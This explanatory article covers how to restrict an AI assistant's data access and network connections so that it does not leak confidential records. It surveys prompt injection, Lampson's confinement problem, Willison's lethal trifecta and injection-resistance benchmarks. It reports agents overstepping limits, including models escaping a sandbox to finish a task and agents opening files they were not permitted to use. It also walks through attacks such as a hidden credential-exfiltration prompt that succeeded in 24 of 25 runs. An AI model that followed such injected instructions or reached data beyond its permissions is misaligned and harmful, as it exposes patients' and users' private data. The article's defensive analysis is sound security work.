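# Restricting an AI system's data access and network connections when it handles confidential information

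## Two ways to keep an AI system from leaking confidential data

Confidential data is information that only certain people or systems are entitled to receive, such as patient records, payroll files or unreleased source code. An organisation that lets an AI system work with such data can protect it in two ways. It can instruct or train the system to keep the data secret, which works only to the extent that the system complies. Or it can impose a restriction, which is a limit outside the system, in other software or in the wiring, that applies no matter what the system produces. Many organisations use both.

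A clinic might use an assistant built on a language model to read patient records, answer questions from staff and search the web. When a doctor asks whether a new antibiotic is safe for a certain patient, the assistant opens the patient's record and finds that the patient takes a blood thinner. It then searches the web for interactions between the two drugs and reports back. The receptionist uses the same assistant to move appointments. The model runs on the servers of the provider, the company that sells access to it.

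The clinic could begin every conversation with an instruction never to reveal anything from a patient's record except to staff treating that patient. This is easy to do and leaves the model room for judgement in cases nobody anticipated, but it works only if the model follows the instruction every time, however a question is phrased. Alternatively, the clinic could restrict what the assistant can access. Under the receptionist's login, it could fetch only appointment times, and while a record is open, it could search only a drug reference stored on the clinic's own machine. The receptionist then couldn't get a diagnosis from the assistant with any question, because the assistant wouldn't have it. Other restrictions only limit how much can leak. If the assistant can open only one record per conversation, a conversation can leak at most one record rather than forty thousand.

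Employers already treat people this way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI system to a support worker who can issue refunds: the company gives the worker rules, expects some customers to lie, and has a separate system cap the refunds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in *How we contain Claude across products*, saying that training and instructions shape what a system tends to do, while limits on its surroundings determine what it can do.

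### Models, context, tools and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text it receives, called its context, is the only information it can use apart from what it learned in training. Here, the context consists of the clinic's instructions, the doctor's question, and anything the assistant has looked up so far.

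The model cannot open a database or a web page by itself. It writes a request for a record in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads the request, fetches the record and adds it to the context. A function that the software runs in this way is called a tool. An agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools and a task; the programmer Simon Willison defines agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The clinic can also use this software to restrict what the model can fetch. If the software blocks requests for psychiatric notes when the receptionist is using the system, no text in the context can override the block.

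By the time the doctor gets an answer, the context holds the clinic's instructions, the question, the patient's record and the text of a web page that a stranger wrote. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by putting an instruction in text that the model will read as data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

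David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers fixed SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark passages as data and train models to give them less authority, and both help, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability. David C therefore advises relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

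OpenAI trains its models to recognise and ignore injected instructions, but considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says this is because the most effective attacks now look like ordinary business correspondence containing a false premise. Spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the background a person would use. Models have still become much harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with an automatic approval check switched on. Willison welcomed the result and wanted more outsiders to confirm it.

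### Where leaks start and how data gets out

Anthropic sorts the dangers of its own agents by whether they come from the user, the model, or an outside attacker. Users can leak data carelessly or deliberately. Diaz (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* that a hospital worker put patient data into an AI tool the employer had not approved. Limits on an approved assistant would not have helped, because the data never went through one. Insiders have been a problem for as long as people have shared computers. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder already counted online medical systems among those needing protection, and they thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user.

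The model can also leak data without an attacker or a careless doctor being involved. Suppose the clinic's assistant, looking for a rare drug interaction, types the patient's name, age and diagnosis into a public search engine because a detailed query seems likely to return better results. Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox (an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) to finish a task. The company adds that more capable models make fewer blunders but are also better at finding ways around limits that nobody thought to write down.

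Outside attackers use prompt injection or break into the software around the model by conventional means. In practice, the categories overlap. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and got the colleague to run it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt hid an instruction among routine steps to send a file of login credentials to an outside address. The agent sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model had little to detect because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

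Confidential data can leak from an AI assistant in three ways. First, the assistant can reveal it to the wrong person, as when a receptionist asks why a patient cancelled an appointment and the assistant mentions the patient's chemotherapy. Second, the assistant can send the data out in a network request, such as an email. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a request to load an image, or a link that the user clicks, can also leak data, because a web address can contain text. Third, someone can read the data where it is stored or processed. An administrator may have access to the conversation logs, and the provider's servers receive the whole context each time the model runs. The model can't prevent this third kind of leak by obeying an instruction to keep the data confidential, because the provider receives the data anyway.

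### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists described the clinic's position long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who wants to use a program, the service, that somebody else owns and that needs some of the customer's private data to work. Systems of the time could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not given it, but it might still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. The customer can see wrong outputs and use them as evidence when asking for a refund, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

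Lampson called the task of preventing the leak the confinement problem. He required a solution to work for any program, including one written to leak data, though the program doesn't have to keep working while confined. In the clinic's case, the model corresponds to the service and the provider to the service's owner. A stranger who gets an instruction into the context through prompt injection can make a model that wasn't built to leak data behave like a service that was.

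The note lists seven leaks and sorts their channels into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and someone outside can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Covert channels are effects not meant for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Most of the examples have a clear counterpart at the clinic.

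| Leak in Lampson's note | Channel | Counterpart at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The service remembers the data until its owner calls it | Storage | The assistant saves notes, and another user's session loads them |
| 1. It writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | The software writes conversation logs on the provider's servers |
| 2. It makes a temporary file and gives its owner access | Storage | The assistant puts a draft in a folder that outsiders can open |
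| 3. It sends a message to a program its owner controls | Storage | The assistant requests a page from an attacker's website |
| 4. It encodes data in the bill | Legitimate | The length of the answers shows in the provider's usage charges |
| 5. It opens and closes a shared file, and another program watches whether the file is locked | Storage | The assistant books and frees a slot on a public appointment page |
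| 6. It varies its use of the machine, and another program measures the slowdown | Covert | The timing of the assistant's work is visible to others on the same computer |

Lampson assumed that a confined program must have no memory, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next. A model with fixed weights (the numbers learned in training) meets this condition on its own, but many products built around models do not. Anthropic observes that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions.

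The simplest rule that would guarantee confinement is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson called it "quite impractical". A call is any transfer of control that the program causes, so the rule also forbids requests to the operating system. This is necessary because in example 5 a program leaks data by opening a file for reading. Forbidding explicit requests is not enough, because in example 6 the signal comes from work that the operating system does without one, such as moving memory to disk or dividing up processor time. A program under total isolation could hardly run on a shared machine, and the clinic's assistant could use only the text that somebody pasted in.

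Lampson's next rule, transitivity, is looser. It lets a confined program call any program that the customer trusts or that is also confined. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. A public search engine is neither trusted with patient data nor confined, so an assistant that holds a patient record and calls one is unconfined, however well the clinic has locked down everything else. A drug reference that runs on the clinic's own machine and has no outside connection satisfies the rule.

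A confined program can still leak data through storage, legitimate channels such as its bill, and covert channels. Lampson thought storage would be fairly easy to block once someone had found all of it. For the other two he proposed masking, which means that the customer rather than the service determines what goes into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service's owner can accept it or refuse the job. The operating system has to mask covert channels, for instance by slowing the program to a fixed pace. That can take substantial resources. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would keep leakage through them to between a few bits and tens of bits.

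It is debatable how reassuring this is. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system is possible, but conceded in the same passage that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his list of examples as complete because he could think of no others, so the guarantee holds only if he missed none.

Even a leak of a few bits can do serious harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) separates the amount of information that leaks from the harm it does. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which is too few to copy out a medical record but enough to name a diagnosis, and a single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV. An ordinary program would not normally single out the most damaging fact to leak. A capable agent might, if it and the recipient share enough background to settle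 on the same fact without discussing it. The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. Schroeder de Witt accepts that limiting the number of bits still limits the harm when the sender is not strategic, when the two ends cannot coordinate, or when the channel is too narrow even for the worst single fact. Prompt injection makes coordination easier, though, because an attacker who can write to the context can state which fact to send and how to encode it.

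Whatever the clinic does about channels, it can also limit the data available to leak. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires. To check a drug interaction, for example, the assistant needs the medication list and perhaps some test results, but not the psychotherapy notes. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder cited the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless someone has granted it. They argued that a mistake in such a system usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, while a mistake in a system that lists what to forbid lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

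### The lethal trifecta

Lampson's problem covers any program and any leak. In June 2025 Willison, who had earlier coined the term prompt injection, described a narrower and very common case. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, an attacker can use it to steal the data. Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta. The clinic's assistant has all three if it can open a record and a web page in the same conversation. The web tool provides the last two, because a page can contain untrusted text and the request for a page can send data out.

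To steal confidential data through an AI system, an attacker must get an instruction into the model's context, have the model follow it and collect the records, and have the system send them to an address the attacker controls. The theft therefore requires untrusted text, access to the records and an outgoing connection. Removing any one of these stops it, however persuasive the instruction is. A filter that tries to recognise malicious text cannot give the same guarantee, because there are endless ways to phrase an attack. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

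Which ingredient to remove depends on the work, because the task often requires one of them, according to course slides from UT Austin. An agent that reviews code from strangers has to read that code, so its operator should take away the secrets or the network. The clinic's system needs the medical records, and removing untrusted text from them is hard because outsiders write much of any record. Referral letters, scanned forms and patient messages could all carry an instruction, and they would still reach the system if it had no web browser.

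The remaining option is to restrict the outgoing connection, which Willison considers by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests. OpenAI cautions that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, so a doctor could in principle get bad advice from a tampered page even though no record leaves the clinic. The clinic could also split the job between two agents, one that reads records without web access and another that searches the web without access to records. The doctor would type the drug names into the second agent by hand.

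The trifecta covers theft by an outsider who gets text in front of the model, but several of the clinic's leaks don't require all three of its elements. The leak to the receptionist about the chemotherapy requires only that the assistant have access to the record. The leak of the patient's name in a search query requires access to the record and a connection, but no hostile text. In Anthropic's exercise, an employee entered the attacker's words, a source that someone listing untrusted sources might well overlook. Prompt injection can also do damage without leaking anything, for instance by making the assistant alter a prescription. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, identifies this as the gap in his own scheme and credits Meta's "Rule of Two" with filling it by also counting the power to change things.

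Cutting the assistant's outgoing connection would prevent both data theft through prompt injection and web searches that reveal confidential information. The receptionist would still learn about the patient's chemotherapy unless the clinic also limited what the assistant can fetch under the receptionist's login. The model's provider would also still receive every record the assistant opens, as long as the model runs on the provider's machines.

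## How reliably models follow instructions to keep data confidential

Until the clinic limits what the assistant can fetch, it relies entirely on the assistant following its instructions to keep the diagnosis from the receptionist. Developers have made models much better at following instructions, and in some published tests the newest models resist more than 99 per cent of attacks. But in other tests, including some on models less than a year old, attackers succeed most of the time.

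### How developers produce compliance

The simplest tool is the system prompt, a block of text that the operator puts at the start of the context. The clinic's instruction never to reveal anything from a record except to treating staff would go there. A system prompt takes little effort to write and can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic reported the effect of its own system prompt in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests that it published with the model. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 94 per cent of the time with the one that claude.ai uses. In conversations about elections, the figures were 90 and 88 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither test involved confidential data, but together they suggest that a system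 prompt helps much more in some areas than in others, and that some failures can remain even where it helps a lot.

A system prompt is text, and later text can contradict it. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, an ordering usually called an instruction hierarchy. Typically the operator's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Developers train the model on many conversations in which a lower-ranked passage contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher. They can also train models directly to judge what to disclose. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes CI-RL, a method that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach agents which disclosures suit which setting.

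Developers also add classifiers, which are programs, often small language models, that score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. One classifier can check web pages and tool results before they enter the model's context, and another can check what the model is about to send. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

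Whoever installs a classifier has to choose the score at which it blocks a document. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 outside documents a month and five of them contain an attack. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents would hold up about 100 referral letters a month. The clinic could hold up fewer by raising the threshold, but then more of the five attacks would get through.

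System prompts and training can make a model less likely to disclose confidential data, but they can't make disclosure impossible. At each step the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. By changing the scores, a system prompt or training can make the word "chemotherapy" a million times less likely in an answer to the receptionist, but it can't reduce the word's probability to zero, and different text in the context can raise the score again. Many operators let the software choose only among the most likely tokens, which excludes rare ones, but the context also determines which tokens are most likely. If the software never fetched the record, the model has no diagnosis to copy and could at most guess it.

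Classifiers are harder to categorize because they run outside the main model and can stop a message it has already written. But a classifier's output is still a learned estimate about text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic therefore groups classifiers with system prompts and training, separately from limits on the agent's environment.

### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Most published measurements of compliance come from prompt-injection tests. Testers plant an instruction in material that an agent will read, give the agent an ordinary task, and count how often it follows the planted instruction. That instruction may not involve confidential data, so the results are only a proxy for leak rates. Figures from real use would be better but are hard to get. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful,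 authorised request.

Anthropic reports that about 0.1 per cent of single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to earlier failures, they succeeded around 5 to 6 per cent of the time.

The setting matters at least as much as the model. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attacks worked, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent, which is still worrying for a machine that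 holds patient records.

Newer models do better. Digital Applied (2026), using figures from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did worse on coding tasks than the older Opus 4.6, which had a perfect score, probably because the test was harder, as testers keep improving their attacks. Figures from different system cards are therefore hard to compare unless the test stayed the same.

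OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model was 99.99 per cent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent robust to indirect ones. A direct attack arrives in the conversation itself, while an indirect one sits in outside content that the model reads while working. The failure rate for indirect attacks was nearly 300 times that for direct ones. Indirect attacks also matter more for the clinic's assistant, because it reads referral letters and web pages all day.

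The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 is more limited. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, built a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model's perfect scores on all other known benchmarks overstated its resistance to attack.

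| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | about 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark, 100 adaptive attempts | about 5–6% | Anthropic |
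| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |

### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. Then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

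1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. After 693 attempts, the chance is about even. Indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87 per cent of the time in OpenAI's test. At that rate, an attacker would need only 24 attempts for an even chance, if real attacks are as good as those in the test.

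For Opus 4.7, Anthropic measured 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts, well below the 9.5 per cent that a rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt would give if the attempts were independent. Rounding alone could explain the gap. A rate of "roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent, which would give between 4.9 and 13.9 per cent after 100 attempts.

The attempts probably aren't independent either. Some situations are easier to attack than others, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts works. Suppose an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working in one situation out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate for single attempts is 0.1 per cent, but 100 attempts in each situation would succeed at least once in only 6.3 per cent of situations, because most of the attempts are made where none can work. But an adaptive attacker learns from each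 failure, which raises the chance of success. The Opus 4.7 figures don't show how large either effect is.

The results for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface are clearer. If attempts with a 17.8 per cent chance of success were independent, attackers would have succeeded in 98 per cent of cases by the 20th attempt and in practically all of them by the 200th. They actually succeeded in 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Every attack failed in about a fifth of the cases, while in others the attackers succeeded quickly. An average rate can therefore mislead the clinic in either direction, since its own set-up may be easier or harder to attack than the average suggests.

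The meaning of a percentage also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The coding test behind Fable 5's 0.41 per cent allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the chance that a single attempt works, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56 per cent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, a single attempt is about 200 times less likely to work than under the first reading.

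In the July 2026 test described earlier, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the failure rate is low, but 720 attempts are too few to show that it is negligible. A model with a failure rate of 0.42 per cent would produce the same result about one time in twenty, and 100 independent attempts on that model would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

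An attacker who will take medical records from any clinic could send just one message to each of 10,000 clinics that use the same assistant. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about ten clinics would leak records.

### An attack that arrived through the user

In most of these tests, the attacker's text reaches the model as data that it should distrust. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the text instead arrived as the user's own request, and Claude Code sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

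Defences that rely on intent compare what the agent does with what the user wants. If a doctor asks about a drug and a web page tells the assistant to send out a file of passwords, a classifier can detect that the doctor never asked for the transfer. In the exercise, the user's message itself asked for the transfer, so the agent's actions matched the request. Ranking instructions by source didn't help, because the attacker's words had the user's rank. OpenAI's reported 99.99 per cent robustness to direct attacks doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because it concerns attacks on the instruction hierarchy, in which a message tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. A request to read a file and send it somewhere, which programmers make every day, need not override any instruction.

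Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Some contractors would surely have asked why a set-up routine needed to send login details to an unfamiliar address, but an employer couldn't count on that.

The 96 per cent success rate comes from 25 runs of a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often attacks through users succeed in general. It does show that an attack can work reliably once someone has found the right wording. Even when the average success rate across many attacks is low, a few may work almost every time, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it against everyone who runs the same model.

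After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in Anthropic's Slack channels to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The prompt could now reach an agent as data, without any employee pasting it in. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also leak data when nobody is attacking it, for example by entering a patient's name and diagnosis into a public search engine. Researchers call this oversharing, and a model that passes every injection test could still do it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several benchmarks that measure oversharing.

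One of these, AgentDAM, measures whether agents doing tasks on websites practise data minimisation, which means using no more private data than the task requires. An assistant booking a scan through a hospital's web form would do badly if it pasted the patient's whole history into the comments box. Another, CIMemories, tests how agents reuse facts about a person that they have stored from earlier conversations. A stored psychiatric diagnosis, for example, belongs in a referral to a psychiatrist but not in a letter cancelling the patient's gym membership.

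The SPILLAGE benchmark extends the idea to actions that contain no private text, such as clicks and scrolling. If the assistant filters a public directory of specialists by "HIV" just after opening a patient's record, the website's operator can learn something about the patient even though the assistant has typed nothing about them. A classifier that reads outgoing messages would miss this leak.

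Shim and colleagues conclude from this work that agents overshare even during routine tasks. An earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, showed that models don't always follow the privacy norms they know. A model may correctly answer that a diagnosis doesn't belong in an email to a patient's landlord, then include it when writing the email. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt reduced inappropriate disclosures, but even the leading models of the time still made some.

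A second check on the agent's actions catches some of the first model's mistakes. Claude Code has an automatic mode that reviews actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic found that it stops about 83 per cent of "overeager" behaviour, a category that includes oversharing and other cases where the agent goes further than the user wanted.

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to oversharing, with ordinary tasks in place of attacks. Suppose the assistant discloses something it shouldn't in one task out of 1,000. That rate would look excellent in a system card, but a clinic that gives the assistant 200 tasks a day should expect a leak about every five days. Most leaks would be trivial, but no one would control which information got out.

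### The model as both guard and target

Shim and colleagues think that defences of this kind share a structural weakness. The model uses its context to judge whether to disclose something, and an adversary can write part of that context, so the attack targets the same model that is supposed to protect the data.

To test the argument, the researchers used SPR-D2, a strong existing defence. An earlier project had developed it by simulating attacks on a defending agent and rewriting the agent's prompt after leaks. The resulting prompt requires the agent to check who sent each request for information, ask the person whom the data concerns for consent, and release nothing until consent arrives from that person's own account. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from an agent that holds it. Against the earlier project's own attacks, which used false urgency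 and forged consent, agents using the prompt leaked 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the protected items.

Shim and colleagues then tried three new approaches, none of which used prompt injection. One presented the exchange as joint work on a shared document, another drew conclusions from what the agent declined to change, and the third used separate channels for the request and the disclosure. Leakage rose to between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent.

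The failure was clearest with the shared document. The procedure starts "when a request for information is received", but the model treated the document as ordinary teamwork and never started the procedure, so the attacker didn't have to defeat any of the checks. The problem also appeared outside simulation. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services, the second approach leaked 34.7 per cent of items despite PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a language model looks for privacy violations while the agent works.

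Shim and colleagues' figures show that a defence tuned against known attacks failed badly against three new ones. They don't show that every future prompt will fail, and a sceptic could reply that the next version will cover these attacks. The researchers also designed the attacks to beat this kind of defence, and they had their own alternative to promote, FlowSeal, which checks outgoing actions in separate software. Regardless of the figures, though, any prompt that lists conditions relies on the model to recognise from the conversation when one applies, and the other party helps write that conversation.

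Tran and colleagues reach the same conclusion from network engineering. Under an old principle in that field, a function belongs at the endpoints of a network if only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. For outgoing data the endpoint is the agent, and if outsiders can manipulate the agent, nobody can rely on it to police itself. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, so it supports the conclusion only by argument.

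One argument for relying on models to comply is that failure rates are falling fast. In the coding test, Fable 5 failed one-fifth as often as Opus 4.8. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their study partly because models now resist it better, and they cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. If this continues, an assistant may soon be less likely to leak a record than a tired member of staff, and many organisations would accept that level of risk.

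How much an improvement helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the number of attempts needed for a given overall chance of success is roughly proportional to 1/p. A fivefold reduction in p therefore means that the attacker has to try about five times as often, which may take little extra effort if the attack is automated. A clinic that notices the attack and blocks the sender after ten attempts is much better protected, because if p is 0.1 per cent, the attacker has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding within those ten attempts.

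The other reply is that some decisions about disclosure need judgement, which fixed rules can't supply. Tran and colleagues concede this, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In that theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The same blood test result may properly go to a cardiologist but not to the patient's employer, and to a travel insurer only if the patient has agreed.

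A permission system could encode those three cases, but a referral letter to a cardiologist the clinic has already approved would be harder to handle. The letter should mention the patient's blood thinner and probably shouldn't mention an abortion ten years ago, unless the history of clotting makes it relevant. Tran and colleagues point out that a rule blocking unapproved recipients can't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved one. They propose that software outside the agent enforce the clear-cut rules and pass doubtful cases to a separate check that takes context into account. That check may use language models, so the clinic would still depend on a model's judgement for what the letter says.

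## Limiting the data the system can read

An AI system can't leak data it never received. No prompt injection can extract such data, and no covert channel can carry it out.

A limit on what the system can read holds only if something outside the model enforces it. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the data an agent is authorised to use from the data it can reach. They asked web agents to fill in forms and gave them a summary document that lacked one required value. The value was in other files or account pages, which the agent could open but the user hadn't offered for the task. The forms also had optional fields, with notes suggesting that extra detail would help, but none contained a prompt injection. Many agents went through the other files and put much of what they found there into the form. Completed forms averaged about 37 per cent on a score where 100 per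 cent means disclosing every kind of off-limits data.

The researchers then told the agents exactly which sources and fields they could use. On a medical intake form, these instructions stopped the disclosures, but agents kept opening files they had no permission to use. The share of forms they completed correctly also fell from 41.7 to about 30 per cent. On a job application, the instructions made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that usually finished the task.

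Agents also read more data than they need when no website encourages them to. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,182 tasks, with the minimum data for each task fixed in advance. In one task, the agent needed two blood-sugar results from a patient's record. It could request those two fields by name or type an asterisk to get everything, including the patient's national identity number and home address. Across ten models, the newest from 2025, agents took in data outside the task's scope in 7 to 52 per cent of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally overreached more, although GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and overreached less than half as often. Adding a privacy instruction to the system prompt removed less than half of the excess reading in each of the five models tested with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting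 the tool itself, so that a request for everything returns only the permitted fields.

### Withholding whole sources

The strongest limit is to leave a data source unconnected, because then nobody has to judge which parts of it are safe for the system to read. For example, an assistant that only reschedules a clinic's appointments needs the calendar but not the folder of scanned letters.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, limits access to files. The user picks a folder, and the software mounts it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. Code running in the virtual machine can't access any other files on the user's computer, except those in a settings folder. The whole agent ran in the virtual machine in the first version. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model outside, because the product had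 been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, but the agent's code still runs inside.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The agent can read every file in all three modes, so they help protect files from damage but don't prevent leaks. To limit leaks, the user has to choose a smaller folder, or an administrator can set an allowlist of folders that staff may mount. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, can sit inside an approved folder and point to something outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed.

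A boundary of this kind would have stopped the theft of login credentials in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, because the agent couldn't have opened the file that held them. But it doesn't protect the files inside the boundary. A receptionist who mounts the whole "Documents" folder to save time lets the agent read everything in it, and any connector the user adds, such as one to an email account, gives it another source of data.

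### Selecting fields for each task

Many tasks need part of a source. The agent that carries out the task is a poor choice to decide which part, because the people it deals with can influence the decision. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, a project from Google, gave the decision to a separate model:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table, before the system has any contact with the third party.
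2. A selector model reads the task, the user's profile and a general rule about sharing, and picks the fields that the task needs.
3. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the third party.
4. If the third party asks for anything else, the system can put the request to the user, who may approve it.

A single agent answers a third party's message using the task and the user's whole profile. In the split design, a selector first uses the task to choose data from the profile, and a second model then answers the message using only the task and that selection. Because the selector does not receive the message, nothing the third party writes can change the selection. Even if the third party completely fools the second model, it can get no more of the profile than the selector chose.

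The researchers tested this defense against context hijacking, their term for an attack in which the third party invents circumstances that would make sharing reasonable. Training a model to resist this attack is harder than training it never to give out a bomb recipe, because it should sometimes share the data. For example, it is appropriate to share health details with a doctor's office, so an attacker can pretend to be one. Less plausible stories also worked, including one about an alien invasion.

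The test used 20 invented people with 26 profile fields each and eight tasks. The third party asked for one field at a time and got one reply. Utility is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate ones on which it protected the data. These are the results for the easier part of the test, in per cent:

| Model | Design | Utility, no attack | Privacy, no attack | Privacy under attack |
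|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Single agent | 98.9 | 94.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemini Ultra | Split | 88.7 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemini Pro | Single agent | 74.1 | 95.7 | 37.6 |
| Gemini Pro | Split | 65.5 | 97.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4 | Single agent | 79.6 | 93.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4 | Split | 78.9 | 97.0 | 86.8 |
| Mistral Large | Single agent | 87.1 | 88.9 | 34.8 |
| Mistral Large | Split | 83.2 | 95.7 | 90.9 |

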